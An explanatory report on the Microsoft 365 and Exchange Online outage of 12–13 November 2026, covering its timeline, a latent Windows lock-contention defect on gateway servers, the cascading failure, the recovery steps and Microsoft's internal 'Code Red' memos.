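# The Microsoft outage of November 2026 and its effects on Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude

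## What happened on 12 and 13 November 2026

On 12 and 13 November 2026, a failure in Microsoft's servers cut off most users of Exchange Online, the company's email and calendar service. The outage lasted almost 24 hours. It also disrupted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for work; parts of Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program; and the ChatGPT and Claude features that read Microsoft mail, calendars and files. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the cause was a defect in Windows that made servers stop responding under heavy load.

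Downdetector, a website that collects users' reports of service problems, received more than 7.7 million reports about Microsoft services in the 60 hours after the outage began. Kehoe (2026), in *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*, ranked the outage as the largest on the site since October 2025, when Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an outage. Kehoe is an analyst at Ookla, which owns Downdetector.

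### The services involved

Microsoft 365 is a subscription suite of online office services, including email, Teams, file storage and Copilot. Organisations pay for more than 450 million seats, or individual user licences, according to Kehoe. Exchange Online is the suite's service for mail and calendars. Many people know it only through Outlook, the family of programs for reaching it from a computer, a phone or a web browser. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), a summary of Microsoft's final report, lists all of these routes among those that failed, along with the interfaces that other companies' software uses. Switching programs therefore helped few people.

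The routes failed together because they go through the same gateway servers, which receive users' connections and forward them to the service. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) compares these servers to a front door. The servers are part of Microsoft's platform, and the wider internet kept working. Ookla measured no change in the round-trip time for signals between phones and the main content networks.

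Microsoft 365 Copilot can draw on a user's mail, calendar, chats and files. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude reach the same material through connectors, which let an AI assistant read or act on data held in another company's service. A connector cannot work when that service does not respond. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage passes 12 hours* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported problems with their Microsoft 365 connectors.

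Most of what the public knows about the failure comes from Microsoft's post-incident reports, the written accounts it gives customers of an outage, its cause and the planned repairs. Microsoft's *MO1221364* (2026), a notice from an outage in January 2026, indicates that customers can expect a preliminary report within two business days and a final one within five. Microsoft kept to that schedule in November, dating the preliminary report 15 November and the final one 20 November. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Charles Lamanna, Microsoft's executive vice president for Copilot, agents and platform, posted a shortened version of the preliminary report on X on 16 November.

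Office Watch, working from Microsoft's preliminary report, assured readers that no email was lost. Microsoft acknowledged in its final report, which replaces the preliminary one, that some messages never reached their recipients, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026).

### From the first notices to the formal closure

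The first public sign of trouble came at 15:40 UTC on Thursday 12 November, when Microsoft wrote on X that it was investigating problems with Teams in North America (all times that follow are UTC unless marked as local). At 17:09 it announced that Teams had fully recovered. *Microsoft Works To Address Massive Outage Across Copilot, Teams* (Millward, 2026) recorded these notices and the ones that followed. Microsoft later put the start of the Exchange Online failure at 16:20, 49 minutes before it declared Teams restored. It issued its first notice about Exchange Online at 17:54, an hour and 34 minutes after that start time.

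In that notice, Microsoft said the problem was in the Americas, but users had noticed it earlier and over a wider area. Reports to Downdetector began to climb at about 17:25, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft Outlook, Teams outage eases after over a day; recovery timeline uncertain* (2026), and British reports jumped tenfold at 17:43, according to Stanciuc. At 18:07, Microsoft extended its warning to users in any region.

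At 18:35 Microsoft blamed the connection errors on high load in part of its infrastructure across several regions, and at 18:48 it began to spread connections more widely across its servers. By 19:12 it had paused all software deployments and was restarting affected machines. At 19:31 it corrected its diagnosis, saying that load was high because a number of servers had unexpectedly dropped out and left the others to carry their work, not because traffic had grown. A reporter from CRN, Millward's publication, found that Microsoft's service status page was also down for a while.

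The failure lasted through the night in America, so it affected other regions as their working day began. Reports peaked on Friday at around 9 a.m. local time in Japan (midnight UTC), 10:15 a.m. in India (04:45 UTC) and around 9 a.m. in Britain, according to Kehoe's figures. Microsoft had announced encouraging results from its first measures, but Stanciuc reported that it conceded overnight that rerouting and blocking traffic had brought only partial improvement. Engineers started installing a software fix at 07:20 on Friday, and webmail was back to normal worldwide by 14:17.

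Lamanna first expressed regret in a post on X dated 13 November, which said that Microsoft was working on the problem and had no indication of malicious activity. A fuller apology had followed by Friday evening, when CNA's *Microsoft 'deeply sorry' as outage triggers global chaos* (2026) also reported the company's announcement of a broad recovery and its assurance that neither a cyberattack nor AI had caused the failure. Lamanna apologised again when posting the summary of the preliminary report, writing, "We are deeply sorry for the impact to all our customers" (quoted in Kelly, *Microsoft 365 outage*, 2026).

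Microsoft dates the end of the impact to 16:10 on Friday 13 November. It monitored the service and cleared delayed mail for another 12 hours, then declared the incident resolved at 04:15 on Saturday. That continued work probably explains why The Straits Times reported at 19:27 on Friday, more than three hours after the impact officially ended, that Microsoft still had no timeline for full recovery. On Monday 16 November, Microsoft was still restoring affected Teams devices, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft 365 Down Again?* (2026), and users were reporting new problems.

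### The Teams incident before the outage

The Teams incident and the Exchange Online failure may have had a common origin. Microsoft's notice about Teams came only 40 minutes before the official start of the Exchange Online failure. About 15 hours before the outage, according to Office Watch, Microsoft's systems automatically moved Teams traffic onto the gateway servers that Exchange Online uses, and the added load later helped bring those servers down. The Teams incident also affected North America, the region whose daily peak in traffic completed the overload.

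The timing is weaker evidence of a connection than it first appears. The move took place at roughly 01:20, some 14 hours before the Teams notice, and Office Watch describes it as routine. A rising morning load could explain the delay, but not why Teams recovered at 17:09, while the gateway servers were collapsing. Microsoft names three conditions that set off the defect in the executive summary of its final report: reduced capacity, the shift of Teams traffic and peak North American use. It does not list the morning's Teams incident. Millward, writing during the outage, also thought the two problems appeared separate. They overlapped in time, but the evidence does not establish a connection.

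### How long the outage lasted

The outage officially lasted 23 hours 50 minutes, from 16:20 on 12 November to 16:10 on 13 November. Microsoft gave that figure in its preliminary report, according to *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026), and the times in the final report match it. Other figures range from about 10 hours to more than 30, mainly because writers chose different start or end times.

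Some writers were counting while the outage continued. Stanciuc's article, with "12 hours" in its headline, appeared at 07:50 on Friday, when 15 and a half hours had passed since the official start. The figure of nearly 10 hours is harder to account for. It stands in the headline of Gupta (2026), in *Microsoft Outlook outage, Teams and Copilot down for nearly 10 hours*, on a page last updated at 00:08 on Friday. Less than eight hours had passed by then, or about eight and a half if one counts from the Teams notice. (The Microsoft 365 outage of January 2026 did last 9 hours 50 minutes, so the two are easy to confuse.)

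An outage of 17 or 18 hours fits what an individual customer experienced. Redmond, who writes about administering Microsoft 365, began receiving email again at around 10:00 on Friday, after nearly 18 hours without it. Microsoft's count was six hours longer because the company measures an incident by the recovery of the service, not by any one customer's experience.

The headline of Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* (2026) gives the duration as 24 hours, which is the official figure rounded up. The Straits Times reported "more than 24 hours", slightly longer than Microsoft's figure, but its article came out two days before the date of the preliminary report.

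Two calculations give totals above 30 hours. The first runs from the official start to the formal closure on Saturday, which is 35 hours 55 minutes. Microsoft spent a third of that time on monitoring and the mail backlog. The second uses a start time that looks like a clerical error. Redmond noticed that Microsoft's service history showed a start of 10:05 on Thursday, more than six hours too early. Counting from then to the official end gives 30 hours 5 minutes.

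365Fanatic notes that the severity of the outage varied with the region, the hour and the method of connection. Some people had partial or intermittent access to email throughout the official 23 hours 50 minutes.

### What the Downdetector figures measure

Downdetector's total of 7.7 million reports is far below the number of people the outage affected, because most people who lose a service do not report it. Even if each report came from a different paying user, the total would equal only about 1.7% of Microsoft's 450 million paid seats, yet most Exchange Online users could not reach their mailboxes.

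Some users also report the wrong service. Complaints about Gmail rose to more than 40 times their normal level. Kehoe thinks it likely that messages to Outlook users were bouncing back and that the senders blamed Gmail.

Published peaks differ because they cover different areas and intervals. Reports from the United States reached about 14,000 a minute at 18:25 on Thursday, according to Kehoe, while The Straits Times gives a worldwide peak of nearly 20,000 a minute, more than 1,500 times the usual level. Millward gives much higher figures, divided by product: about 130,000 for Outlook at 18:11, 46,000 for Microsoft 365, 6,000 for Copilot and 5,000 for Teams. Millward doesn't state the interval, but it must be longer than a minute, since the Outlook figure alone is more than six times the worldwide peak per minute. Adding the product figures would not give the number of people affected, because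 the same user may have had trouble with several products.

Many accounts of the outage mention 74 countries and territories. This is how many places Downdetector received reports from within the first hour, as Stanciuc and Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Battling To Fix Global Outlook Outage* (2026) both make clear. CNA left out the time limit and wrote that the outage affected 74 countries, presenting an early count as a total. Kehoe's later count of more than 90 includes only places with at least 1,000 reports each. Neither number measures how many countries Exchange Online failed in, because a country with few Downdetector users can lose its email and hardly appear in the data.

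The figures are more reliable for timing and for comparing outages reported on the same site. By Kehoe's count, worldwide reports stayed above roughly 20% of their hourly peak for about 20 hours. The next longest among the past year's large outages was about 9 hours, when the games platform Steam failed on Christmas Eve 2025.

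## Exchange Online: how a Windows defect stopped the gateway servers

In July 2026, Microsoft introduced the defect that later stopped the gateway servers, in a Windows fix made for these machines. It saw no ill effects for more than three months. On 12 November, three conditions together raised the load on the servers enough to trigger the defect. Servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to the remaining ones, and those stopped too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

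### The July fix

Microsoft calls the fault a latent defect, meaning a flaw in running software that causes no harm until particular conditions occur. It came from a fix that Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive who apologised for the outage, described as "prepared specifically for Microsoft 365 networking gateway servers" in a post quoted in ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026). The fix passed Microsoft's load tests, which check how a system performs under heavy traffic. It then ran worldwide without problems, Constantin reported.

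In its final report, Microsoft blames a "latent Windows defect". EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026) describes a fix for the gateway software, which is compatible with Microsoft's account because the fix changed Windows code on the gateway servers. According to Microsoft, the defect was specific to a configuration used by Exchange Online and was absent from the standard version of Windows. Customers' own computers did not have the defect and needed no repair.

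### Lock contention and the number of cores

A server works on many requests at once, and each of its processor's cores can run a separate task. Programmers use a lock to protect data that would be corrupted if two tasks changed it at the same moment, such as a shared list of open connections. One task holds the lock, makes its change and releases it, while any other task that needs the data waits. The wait is normally too short to notice. Lock contention occurs when tasks request the lock faster than it becomes free, so a queue forms.

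Contention inside "an internal Windows process" used up the gateway servers' processor time and memory, according to Microsoft's preliminary report, which The Register quoted in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026). Lamanna said that, as a result, requests built up until the servers stopped responding.

The quoted passages do not explain how the two resources ran out, but lock contention can exhaust both in well-known ways. Each waiting request keeps its data in memory, so memory fills as the queue grows. Waiting tasks can also use processor time by repeatedly checking whether the lock is free, and the operating system spends more time switching between them. The server may then look extremely busy while completing very little work.

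Microsoft found that extra cores, which usually help a server, made this problem worse. Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose each request needs 10 milliseconds of processing and holds the lock for one of them. Only one request can hold the lock at a time, so no machine can complete more than 1,000 requests a second. A server with 4 cores can process at most 400 a second, so it reaches its processor's limit well before the lock's. A server with 40 cores has enough processing power for 4,000 requests a second but still cannot complete more than 1,000. If it receives 2,000 a second because it is a powerful machine, its queue grows by 1,000 requests every second.

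A real server can perform worse than this, because cores that are busy checking the lock have less time for useful work. Microsoft's newest and most powerful gateway servers were therefore the most vulnerable.

### Why the tests missed the defect

Microsoft wrote in the preliminary report, as quoted by Slashdot, that "our load testing tended to focus on weaker hardware with fewer cores." Sending more traffic to such hardware may not expose the fault. In the invented example, the 4-core server never completes more than 400 requests a second, so the lock is in use no more than 40% of the time, regardless of traffic. Testers would correctly conclude that the slow server needed a faster processor. They would have to run the same test on a machine with more cores to find the defect.

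Microsoft acknowledged that its tests had also not reproduced the combination of customer traffic and hardware that exposed the defect, according to EconoTimes. The kind of traffic matters as well as the amount, because some requests may need a lock more often, or hold it longer, than others.

Ordinary use did not reveal the problem either. Companies often release a change in stages and watch for trouble before they extend it to more machines. EconoTimes wrote that the rollout of the fix "began" in July, which suggests it was gradual, but months of normal service produced no warning. A staged release is good at catching faults that appear under everyday load, but this one appeared only when the load per server was higher than that.

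### The three conditions of 12 November

The three conditions that Microsoft lists (reduced capacity, added Teams traffic and the North American peak) did not all begin at once.

Nearly 14% of the gateway's server capacity had been out of service since the day before, according to accounts of the preliminary report. With the same traffic, a 14% loss raises the load on each remaining server by about 16%. According to Slashdot, Microsoft wrote that "the service had sufficient capacity headroom" and that the missing servers were being returned to service. Lamanna wrote that the reduction "had no impact on its own".

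Microsoft's systems moved the Teams traffic from an alternate gateway to the primary one, which Exchange Online uses. This was a failover, the automatic movement of traffic from one set of servers to another. EconoTimes reports that it both raised the load and changed the pattern of traffic on the primary gateway. The gateway had been carrying the added traffic for about 15 hours when it collapsed, so Lamanna's phrase "a surge in load" could wrongly suggest a sudden jump just before the collapse.

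The failure officially began at 16:20 UTC, which was 11:20 a.m. in New York and 8:20 a.m. in California. By then the gateway had handled the Teams traffic at reduced capacity through the Asian working day and most of the European one, so the traffic and the reduced capacity were probably not enough to cause the failure by themselves. The North American peak was not enough by itself either, because it had occurred every working day since July without causing an outage.

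In its final report, Microsoft says that even the three conditions combined were within normal operating parameters and would not have disrupted the service without the defect. This is the company's own assessment of its spare capacity, and it has released too few percentages for outsiders to check it. The assessment does explain why nobody at Microsoft had treated the situation as dangerous beforehand.

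### How Microsoft's explanation changed

The two post-incident reports differ most clearly on why capacity was low. Press accounts of the preliminary report attribute the low capacity to a problem that Constantin calls "an unrelated issue from the day before", EconoTimes a separate issue and Office Watch an unrelated fault. In the final report, Microsoft attributes it to planned maintenance.

The difference matters for judging how avoidable the outage was, because a company can postpone planned maintenance, or stop it when other traffic unexpectedly arrives, but has much less control over the timing of a fault. The planned maintenance explanation is more reliable, since it comes from the final report. The figure of nearly 14% comes from the earlier report, and Microsoft gives no percentage in the final report's list of conditions.

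The accounts also differ in which three causes they list. In his summary of the preliminary report, Lamanna listed the latent defect, the increased load and the reduced capacity, and mentioned the American peak as the time when they coincided. In the final report, Microsoft treats the defect as the underlying cause, triggered by three conditions: the peak, the increased load and the reduced capacity. The difference is in presentation, since both versions contain the same four elements.

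### A worked example

Conditions that are harmless separately can cause a failure together, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 identical gateway servers share 7,500 units of load at the daily peak, or 75 units each. A server without the defect can carry 120 units, but one with the defect hangs above 90.

With 14 servers out of service and Teams adding 5% to the traffic, the remaining 86 servers must share 7,875 units. Each carries 91.6 units, slightly above the load at which the defect makes a server hang, so all 86 hang. The table compares this case with others in which one factor is missing. The off-peak case uses 6,000 units of ordinary load, plus the same 5% for Teams.

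| Case | Working servers | Total load | Load per server | Server hangs above | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| All three conditions and the defect | 86 | 7,875 | 91.6 | 90 | Servers hang |
| No loss of capacity | 100 | 7,875 | 78.8 | 90 | Service continues |
| No added Teams traffic | 86 | 7,500 | 87.2 | 90 | Service continues |
| Outside peak hours | 86 | 6,300 | 73.3 | 90 | Service continues |
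| No defect | 86 | 7,875 | 91.6 | 120 | Service continues |

With two more working servers, 88 instead of 86, each would carry 89.5 units and the service would survive. But an engineer who believed the limit was 120 units per server would see no cause for concern at 91.6, because at that limit the service could lose another 20 servers and still cope.

Once servers begin to hang, the margin disappears quickly. If ten more stop, the other 76 must carry 103.6 units each. When only 20 are left, each must carry about 394 units, more than three times the capacity of even a sound server.

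The example treats all servers as identical, but the real ones were not. If only ten of the 86 are new machines that hang above 90 units, and the older ones hang above 100, then only the new machines hang at a load of 91.6 units per server. This raises the load on each of the older servers to 103.6 units, so they hang as well. A defect that affects some machines more severely can therefore bring down the rest.

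### From the first servers to more than 80%

The collapse was a cascading failure, in which each failed server's work moves to the remaining servers and overloads them. Microsoft's traffic controls worked as designed, sending traffic from each unresponsive server to the next healthy one. This works well if the fault is confined to one machine and the others have spare capacity, but here the next server had the same defect and was already close to the same limit.

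Microsoft wrote in its preliminary report that "more than 80 percent of servers were unresponsive" at the lowest point (quoted by Slashdot). Constantin says this happened within two hours, which would be by about 18:20 UTC counting from the official start. American complaints to Downdetector peaked at 18:25. Microsoft didn't issue its first notice about Exchange Online until 17:54, so much of the collapse had probably happened before customers received any official warning.

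Microsoft first described the symptoms, high load and missing servers, and only gradually identified the cause. *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026), a collection of statements and press extracts, includes a later status message in which Microsoft said that "a core process on affected servers is becoming overwhelmed". This was closer to the eventual explanation, but Microsoft did not explain why the process was failing. An Ars Technica article that Tsai links to attributed the outage to failed server health checks, which are routine tests of whether a server can accept traffic. A hung server would fail such a test, so this early explanation is consistent with the later one, but it does not identify the defect.

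According to EconoTimes, Microsoft could move Teams, OneDrive, SharePoint and the Office apps to other gateways, but could not move Exchange Online on the scale required. Exchange Online therefore suffered most. Restarting the servers did not end the overload, because waiting traffic overwhelmed them again.

### Why the failure crossed regions

The North American peak helps explain where the trouble started, but not why users on other continents lost their email. At 16:20 UTC it was 1:20 a.m. in Japan, when few people are at work. Yet Microsoft also had to bring servers back in Asia Pacific and Europe, according to Office Watch.

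Microsoft had barriers that should have prevented this. Fault isolation is designed to stop a failure in one region or group of servers from reaching others, but an isolated region cannot use other regions' spare servers when its own fail. Sharing capacity across regions makes small failures easier to absorb but can let a large one spread.

The invented fleet can illustrate the danger. Suppose its 100 servers are in one region, and another region has 100 servers carrying only 30 units of load each because it is night there. If the first region fails completely and all its traffic moves to the second, the load there rises to 108.8 units a server. Healthy servers, with a limit of 120 units, could handle this, and the transfer would keep the service running. Servers that hang above 90 units would fail, leaving both regions without email. If the regions had been isolated, only the first would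 have lost email.

In the real outage the barriers between regions did not hold, and on 16 November Office Watch noted that Microsoft had not yet explained why. After the final report appeared, Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*, named "a failed containment system" as one of the combined causes of the outage, along with the dormant bug and the reduced capacity. Endicott gives the failed barriers more prominence than Lamanna's summary did, as ABC News reported it, but does not give the technical reason they failed.

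According to Microsoft, the disruption would not have started without the defect. But if isolation had worked, the outage might have been serious but regional instead of spreading globally.

### Whether AI contributed

On 13 November Microsoft stated that the outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents". News organisations shortened this differently. ABC News used the headline "says AI agents not responsible", while CNA reported that Microsoft had ruled out AI as the cause. CNA's version is broader, because AI could contribute to an outage without an agent taking any action, for example by writing the faulty code or generating the traffic that overloaded the servers. A company's spending on AI could also lead it to cut the staff who would have caught the mistake.

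Microsoft's statement most clearly covers an action by an AI agent, a program that can carry out tasks such as changing settings without a person directing each step. The published sequence of events can be explained without one. Microsoft's systems moved the Teams traffic automatically, but Office Watch describes that as routine, and such failover can follow fixed rules without any AI. The statement's timing also makes it somewhat more credible. Engineers had been installing a repair for the faulty code since 07:20 that Friday, so Microsoft knew which code was at fault by the evening, when CNA reported the company's assurance.

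It is less clear whether AI wrote any of that code. Taken literally, "not related to … AI" would rule it out, but the statement is only a few words long and does not mention how Microsoft produced the July fix. In their accounts of Microsoft's explanation, EconoTimes and ABC News describe the fix's purpose in general terms and when it caused harm, but not who or what wrote it. The omission is not evidence either way. The testing failure would have mattered whether a person or an AI wrote the code, since tests on machines with few cores could miss this defect.

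Microsoft said the load during its response came from rerouted traffic, not from an overall increase, according to EconoTimes. It also regarded the three conditions before the collapse as normal. Both statements are evidence against a sudden increase in requests from AI products. But neither includes the share of the gateway's usual traffic that comes from AI assistants, so they leave open whether growing use of AI had already reduced the spare capacity.

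The statement does not address staffing. The main argument that AI was involved in this wider sense comes from *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related* (Allen, 2026), an opinion article by a principal engineer at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Allen discusses the Microsoft outage together with others that month, including failures at banks and a halt to American air traffic. He rejects a cyberattack as the common cause and blames enthusiasm for AI, which he thinks has led executives into bad decisions and made software engineers less careful. He admits that he too has approved code he should have reviewed more thoroughly.

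Allen calls the connection indirect. It is plausible as a general concern about how companies now make software, but applying it to this outage would require evidence about the July fix, such as how Microsoft reviewed it or whether the responsible team had lost experienced people. ABC News has reported that Microsoft offered buyouts to 60,000 employees as its spending on AI grew. The offer shows that staffing was changing, but not that the change affected the gateway team or came before the mistake.

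Other journalists pointed to more ordinary causes for the same run of outages. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, cited "accelerated AI bug discovery" as background, which refers to AI finding faults in software, not creating them. Nield (2026), in *'Plan for more disruption, not less'*, rejected the idea that AI cyberattacks were to blame. That agrees with Microsoft's denial of an attack, but it isn't evidence of who wrote the July fix or how many people checked it.

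## The recovery and the repairs Microsoft promised

Fifteen hours into the outage, Microsoft's engineers began to install the update that ended it almost nine hours later. They had first rerouted traffic, paused other software changes, restarted servers and blocked some traffic. These measures brought only partial relief because the defect remained, and a restarted server hung again once it received too much traffic. Microsoft later promised customers better warnings of outages and set its staff the goal of resolving any future worldwide incident within an hour.

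### Rerouting and the deployment pause

At 18:48 UTC on Thursday, about two and a half hours after the official start of the outage, Microsoft began rerouting connections to spread them more widely across its servers. This first measure works when a few servers are overloaded and the others have room, but by then more than 80% of the gateway servers had probably stopped responding, so few could take extra connections. Switching to other gateways helped Teams and several other services, but not Exchange Online.

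The invented fleet used earlier to explain the collapse shows how much timing matters. Its total load is 7,875 units, and a server with the defect hangs above 90 units. Moving the 375 units of Teams traffic elsewhere before the collapse would have prevented it. Once only 20 servers are left, the same step cuts the load on each from about 394 units to 375, which is still more than four times what a defective server can carry.

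By 19:12 Microsoft had also paused all software deployments. This was a sensible precaution while the cause was unknown, because outages often follow a recent change. A pause can stop a bad update from reaching more machines, and it keeps new changes from complicating the investigation. But the faulty code had been on the servers since July, so the pause did not remove it.

### Why restarted servers hung again

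Restarting a hung server clears its memory and its queue of unfinished requests, so it can briefly work normally. Microsoft was restarting machines by 19:12, but according to Office Watch, the waiting traffic overloaded each one as soon as it came back.

Email programs usually retry automatically when a service does not answer, so a very large number of computers and phones were trying to connect to any server that would respond. A newly restarted server is idle and looks healthy, so traffic controls that favour healthy servers will send it work immediately.

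Suppose that 20 servers in the invented fleet are working and engineers restart one more. An equal share of the load is now 375 units per server, and the new one hangs. Restarting ten together lowers the share to about 263 units, still far too much. Dividing 7,875 by 90 gives 87.5, so the load is safe only with at least 88 servers working at once. Engineers would have to bring back nearly the whole fleet together, including at least two of the 14 machines that were out of service before the trouble began.

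Reconnecting can also take more work than staying connected, because a new connection has to set up encryption and sign in again. That may have made matters worse for individual servers, but it isn't needed to explain the repeated failures, which occur in the example even though the total load stays the same.

### Blocking traffic

Instead of bringing many servers back at once, operators can use load shedding, refusing some requests so that the servers can complete the rest. Users whose requests are refused see an error, but they would have had no service anyway.

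In the invented fleet, 20 defective servers can safely carry 1,800 units of traffic, or about 23% of the total, so operators must refuse the other 77% to keep them running. If operators refused only half, each server would receive 197 units and all 20 would hang.

| Working servers | Safe load with the defect | Share of total | Safe load without the defect | Share of total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
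| 20 | 1,800 | 23% | 2,400 | 30% |
| 50 | 4,500 | 57% | 6,000 | 76% |
| 86 | 7,740 | 98% | 10,320 | 100%, with room to spare |

On these figures, the fleet could recover almost fully without code changes. Operators would admit 1,800 units, add ten servers, admit another 900, and continue until all 86 servers were running and 98% of the traffic was getting through.

However, the operators would have to know that each server's real limit was 90 units. If they relied on the design limit of 120, they would admit 2,400 units to the first 20 servers, which would hang again even though the operators had refused about 70% of the traffic. Microsoft's engineers had a harder problem because the real limit varied with the number of processor cores and the kind of traffic, and the company's load tests had not revealed it.

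Microsoft reported a partial improvement overnight, which may mean that some groups of servers fell below their limit and stayed up while others did not. That would also fit the intermittent access some customers had. Microsoft could have blocked more, but only by deliberately cutting off people who were still getting through some of the time.

### Whether this was a metastable failure

A metastable failure is an overload that sustains itself after the event that set it off has passed. Nathan Bronson and three colleagues introduced the term to research on large computer systems in 2021, in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*. They describe systems that run normally, sometimes for a long time, in a vulnerable state until a large enough shock, the trigger, overloads them. A feedback loop, the sustaining effect, then keeps them overloaded. Recovery takes a strong intervention, such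 as restarting the system or drastically cutting its load.

Retries are the standard example. A server that can answer 100 requests a second might be receiving 80 when a short network fault delays its answers. Every program then sends its request a second time, so the server receives 160 a second. It falls behind, its answers come too late, and the programs keep resending requests after the network has recovered. Users still want 80 answers a second, but the server can no longer provide them.

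In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Lexiang Huang and colleagues described 22 such failures at 11 organisations, which they found in public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of them. The researchers also extended the theory to feedback that reduces a system's capacity instead of adding to its work.

The November outage had this capacity-reducing kind of feedback. Each server that hung left more traffic for the others, and each restarted server received the same excess traffic. Each machine may also have had a smaller loop of its own, if tasks waiting for the lock used processor time that would have helped clear the queue.

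It is harder to show that the overload outlasted its trigger. The best evidence comes from comparing two mornings in Asia. On Thursday the gateway handled the Asian working day's traffic and the added Teams traffic, even though it was short of capacity. On Friday the traffic should have been roughly the same, and Microsoft had moved some of it to other gateways, but most users still could not reach their mailboxes. The North American peak had passed hours earlier, so it could not have been keeping the servers down. In the invented fleet, the off-peak load of 6,300 units is only 73 per server when 86 servers are working, but 315 when 20 are.

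The way the outage ended is less typical of a metastable failure. A restart or a deep cut in load is enough to end a simple metastable failure, without any correction to the software. Microsoft tried both and recovered only after it changed the code. The old code might have recovered if Microsoft had blocked more traffic or returned more servers together, but nobody outside the company can tell. The defect made the gateway vulnerable but does not count as the trigger, since it had been present for more than three months. On balance, the outage was a cascading failure that became metastable once most of the servers had hung.

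Later research tries to find such weaknesses in advance. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Rebecca Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematical models of queues and simulations to identify conditions under which a system could get stuck. Such a model depends on a realistic figure for how much load each server can handle. Microsoft's tests concentrated on weaker machines and would have given a figure that was too high for its newest servers.

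### Reversing a change made in July

Large online services can normally undo a change quickly with a rollback, which reinstalls the previous version of the software, or a feature flag, a setting that turns off a piece of code without installing anything. According to Office Watch, Microsoft's usual tools for undoing changes did not help because the faulty change was months old.

The fix's age could have made it harder to reverse and to identify as the cause. Reinstalling the version from before July would also have removed whatever Microsoft had added since, possibly including security fixes and code that other services had come to need. Programmers often delete a change's feature flag after it has run safely for a while, to keep the software manageable, so Microsoft may no longer have had a switch to turn the fix off. Engineers in an emergency also tend to look first at changes from the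 past few hours or days, and this fix had worked normally for months.

The engineers instead prepared an update that restored the affected code to its earlier working state, and began installing it at 07:20 on Friday. In the invented fleet, this raises each server's limit from 90 units to 120. The fleet then needs 66 servers for the full load instead of 88, and a restarted server is much more likely to stay up.

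The July fix presumably solved some problem on the gateway servers, so going back to the earlier code brings that problem back until Microsoft has a safe replacement.

### The return by region

Engineers brought the servers back in batches, first in Asia Pacific and then in Europe. They began when it was late afternoon in Japan, early morning in western Europe and the middle of the night in New York. Microsoft may have chosen this order for technical reasons, but the order gave Europe a chance of working email for much of Friday and left several hours to prepare for the American day.

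Working by region also makes the task smaller. If one region accounts for 2,000 units of load in the invented fleet, 17 corrected servers can carry it, as long as operators keep other regions' traffic away from them. The operators do not have to wait until 66 servers are ready.

Redmond's email returned less than three hours after the installation started, but webmail took almost seven hours to return to normal worldwide. The impact officially ended at 16:10, late morning in New York and almost exactly the time of day the gateway had begun to fail the day before. The North American peak on Friday was therefore an early test of the repair. At 21:55 UTC that evening, after most of the American working day, Microsoft reported "sustained service recovery" in a message that Millward quoted in a later article.

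The mail that had piled up took longer to deliver, because a repaired system can clear a backlog only with the capacity that new mail doesn't use. For example, if 100 messages a minute arrive for 20 hours and none get through, 120,000 pile up. If the repaired system handles 300 a minute and 100 of those are new, it clears 200 a minute from the backlog and needs another ten hours to finish.

During the outage, Microsoft raised the time Exchange Online keeps trying to deliver a message from 24 hours to 48 so that late messages would not bounce, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *Apagão da Microsoft* (2026), a Brazilian news story about the final report. Under the old limit, a message queued when the outage began would have expired at 16:20 on Friday, ten minutes after the official end, when much of the backlog was still waiting.

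According to Slashdot, Microsoft said it eventually delivered all queued business mail. The messages that expired were for personal Outlook mailboxes unused for more than 30 days, and their senders received delivery failure notices. Microsoft has not said how many messages expired.

### The internal memos

On 20 November, the day of the final report, Microsoft managers also wrote to their staff about the outage. Reuters' *Microsoft declares ‘Code Red’ after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026) reported the contents of their memos four days later. The memos describe shortcomings in Microsoft's engineering systems and crisis response that the public explanation of the defect had mostly omitted.

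Amanda Silver, a Microsoft vice president, compared the engineers' situation to a "fog of war". They exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 Teams chats while the diagnostic data they needed was scattered among several internal tracking systems. *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage* (Landymore, 2026) gives the fullest summary of these details. If the messages were spread evenly over the official duration of the outage, there were almost eight a minute. Nobody could have followed them all while repairing servers, and people could easily have missed a useful observation in a chat they weren't reading.

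Engineers had to combine information about hardware, traffic and failures to see that servers with more cores were failing first, which may help to explain the 15 hours before the update. Microsoft has not published how many of those hours engineers spent finding the cause and how many they spent writing and checking the correction.

The memos also criticise how long Microsoft takes to distribute urgent fixes worldwide. Radar Digital's *Microsoft declares Code Red after Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) makes clear that the figure of up to six days in some coverage comes from a different incident. In November, Microsoft took 8 hours 50 minutes from the first installation to the end of the impact.

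Landymore quotes Lamanna as describing the outage as "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures". Engineers often set an allowance for downtime, since no service can be perfect. Spread over ten years, 23 hours 50 minutes is about 2 hours 23 minutes a year, which means the service would work 99.97% of the time. Lamanna may have calculated this differently, for example by counting affected users, so this is only a rough guide to the standard he had in mind.

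### Code Red and the one-hour target

"Code Red" is Microsoft's most urgent internal designation for this kind of work. Jason Henderson, president of the M365 Core division, told staff that the designation made the response their "highest priority work". Daily Voice's *Microsoft Declares 'Code Red' After Historic Email Outage, Report Says* (2026) dates his memo to 20 November. Henderson wrote that so many Exchange Online customers had never before been without email for so long.

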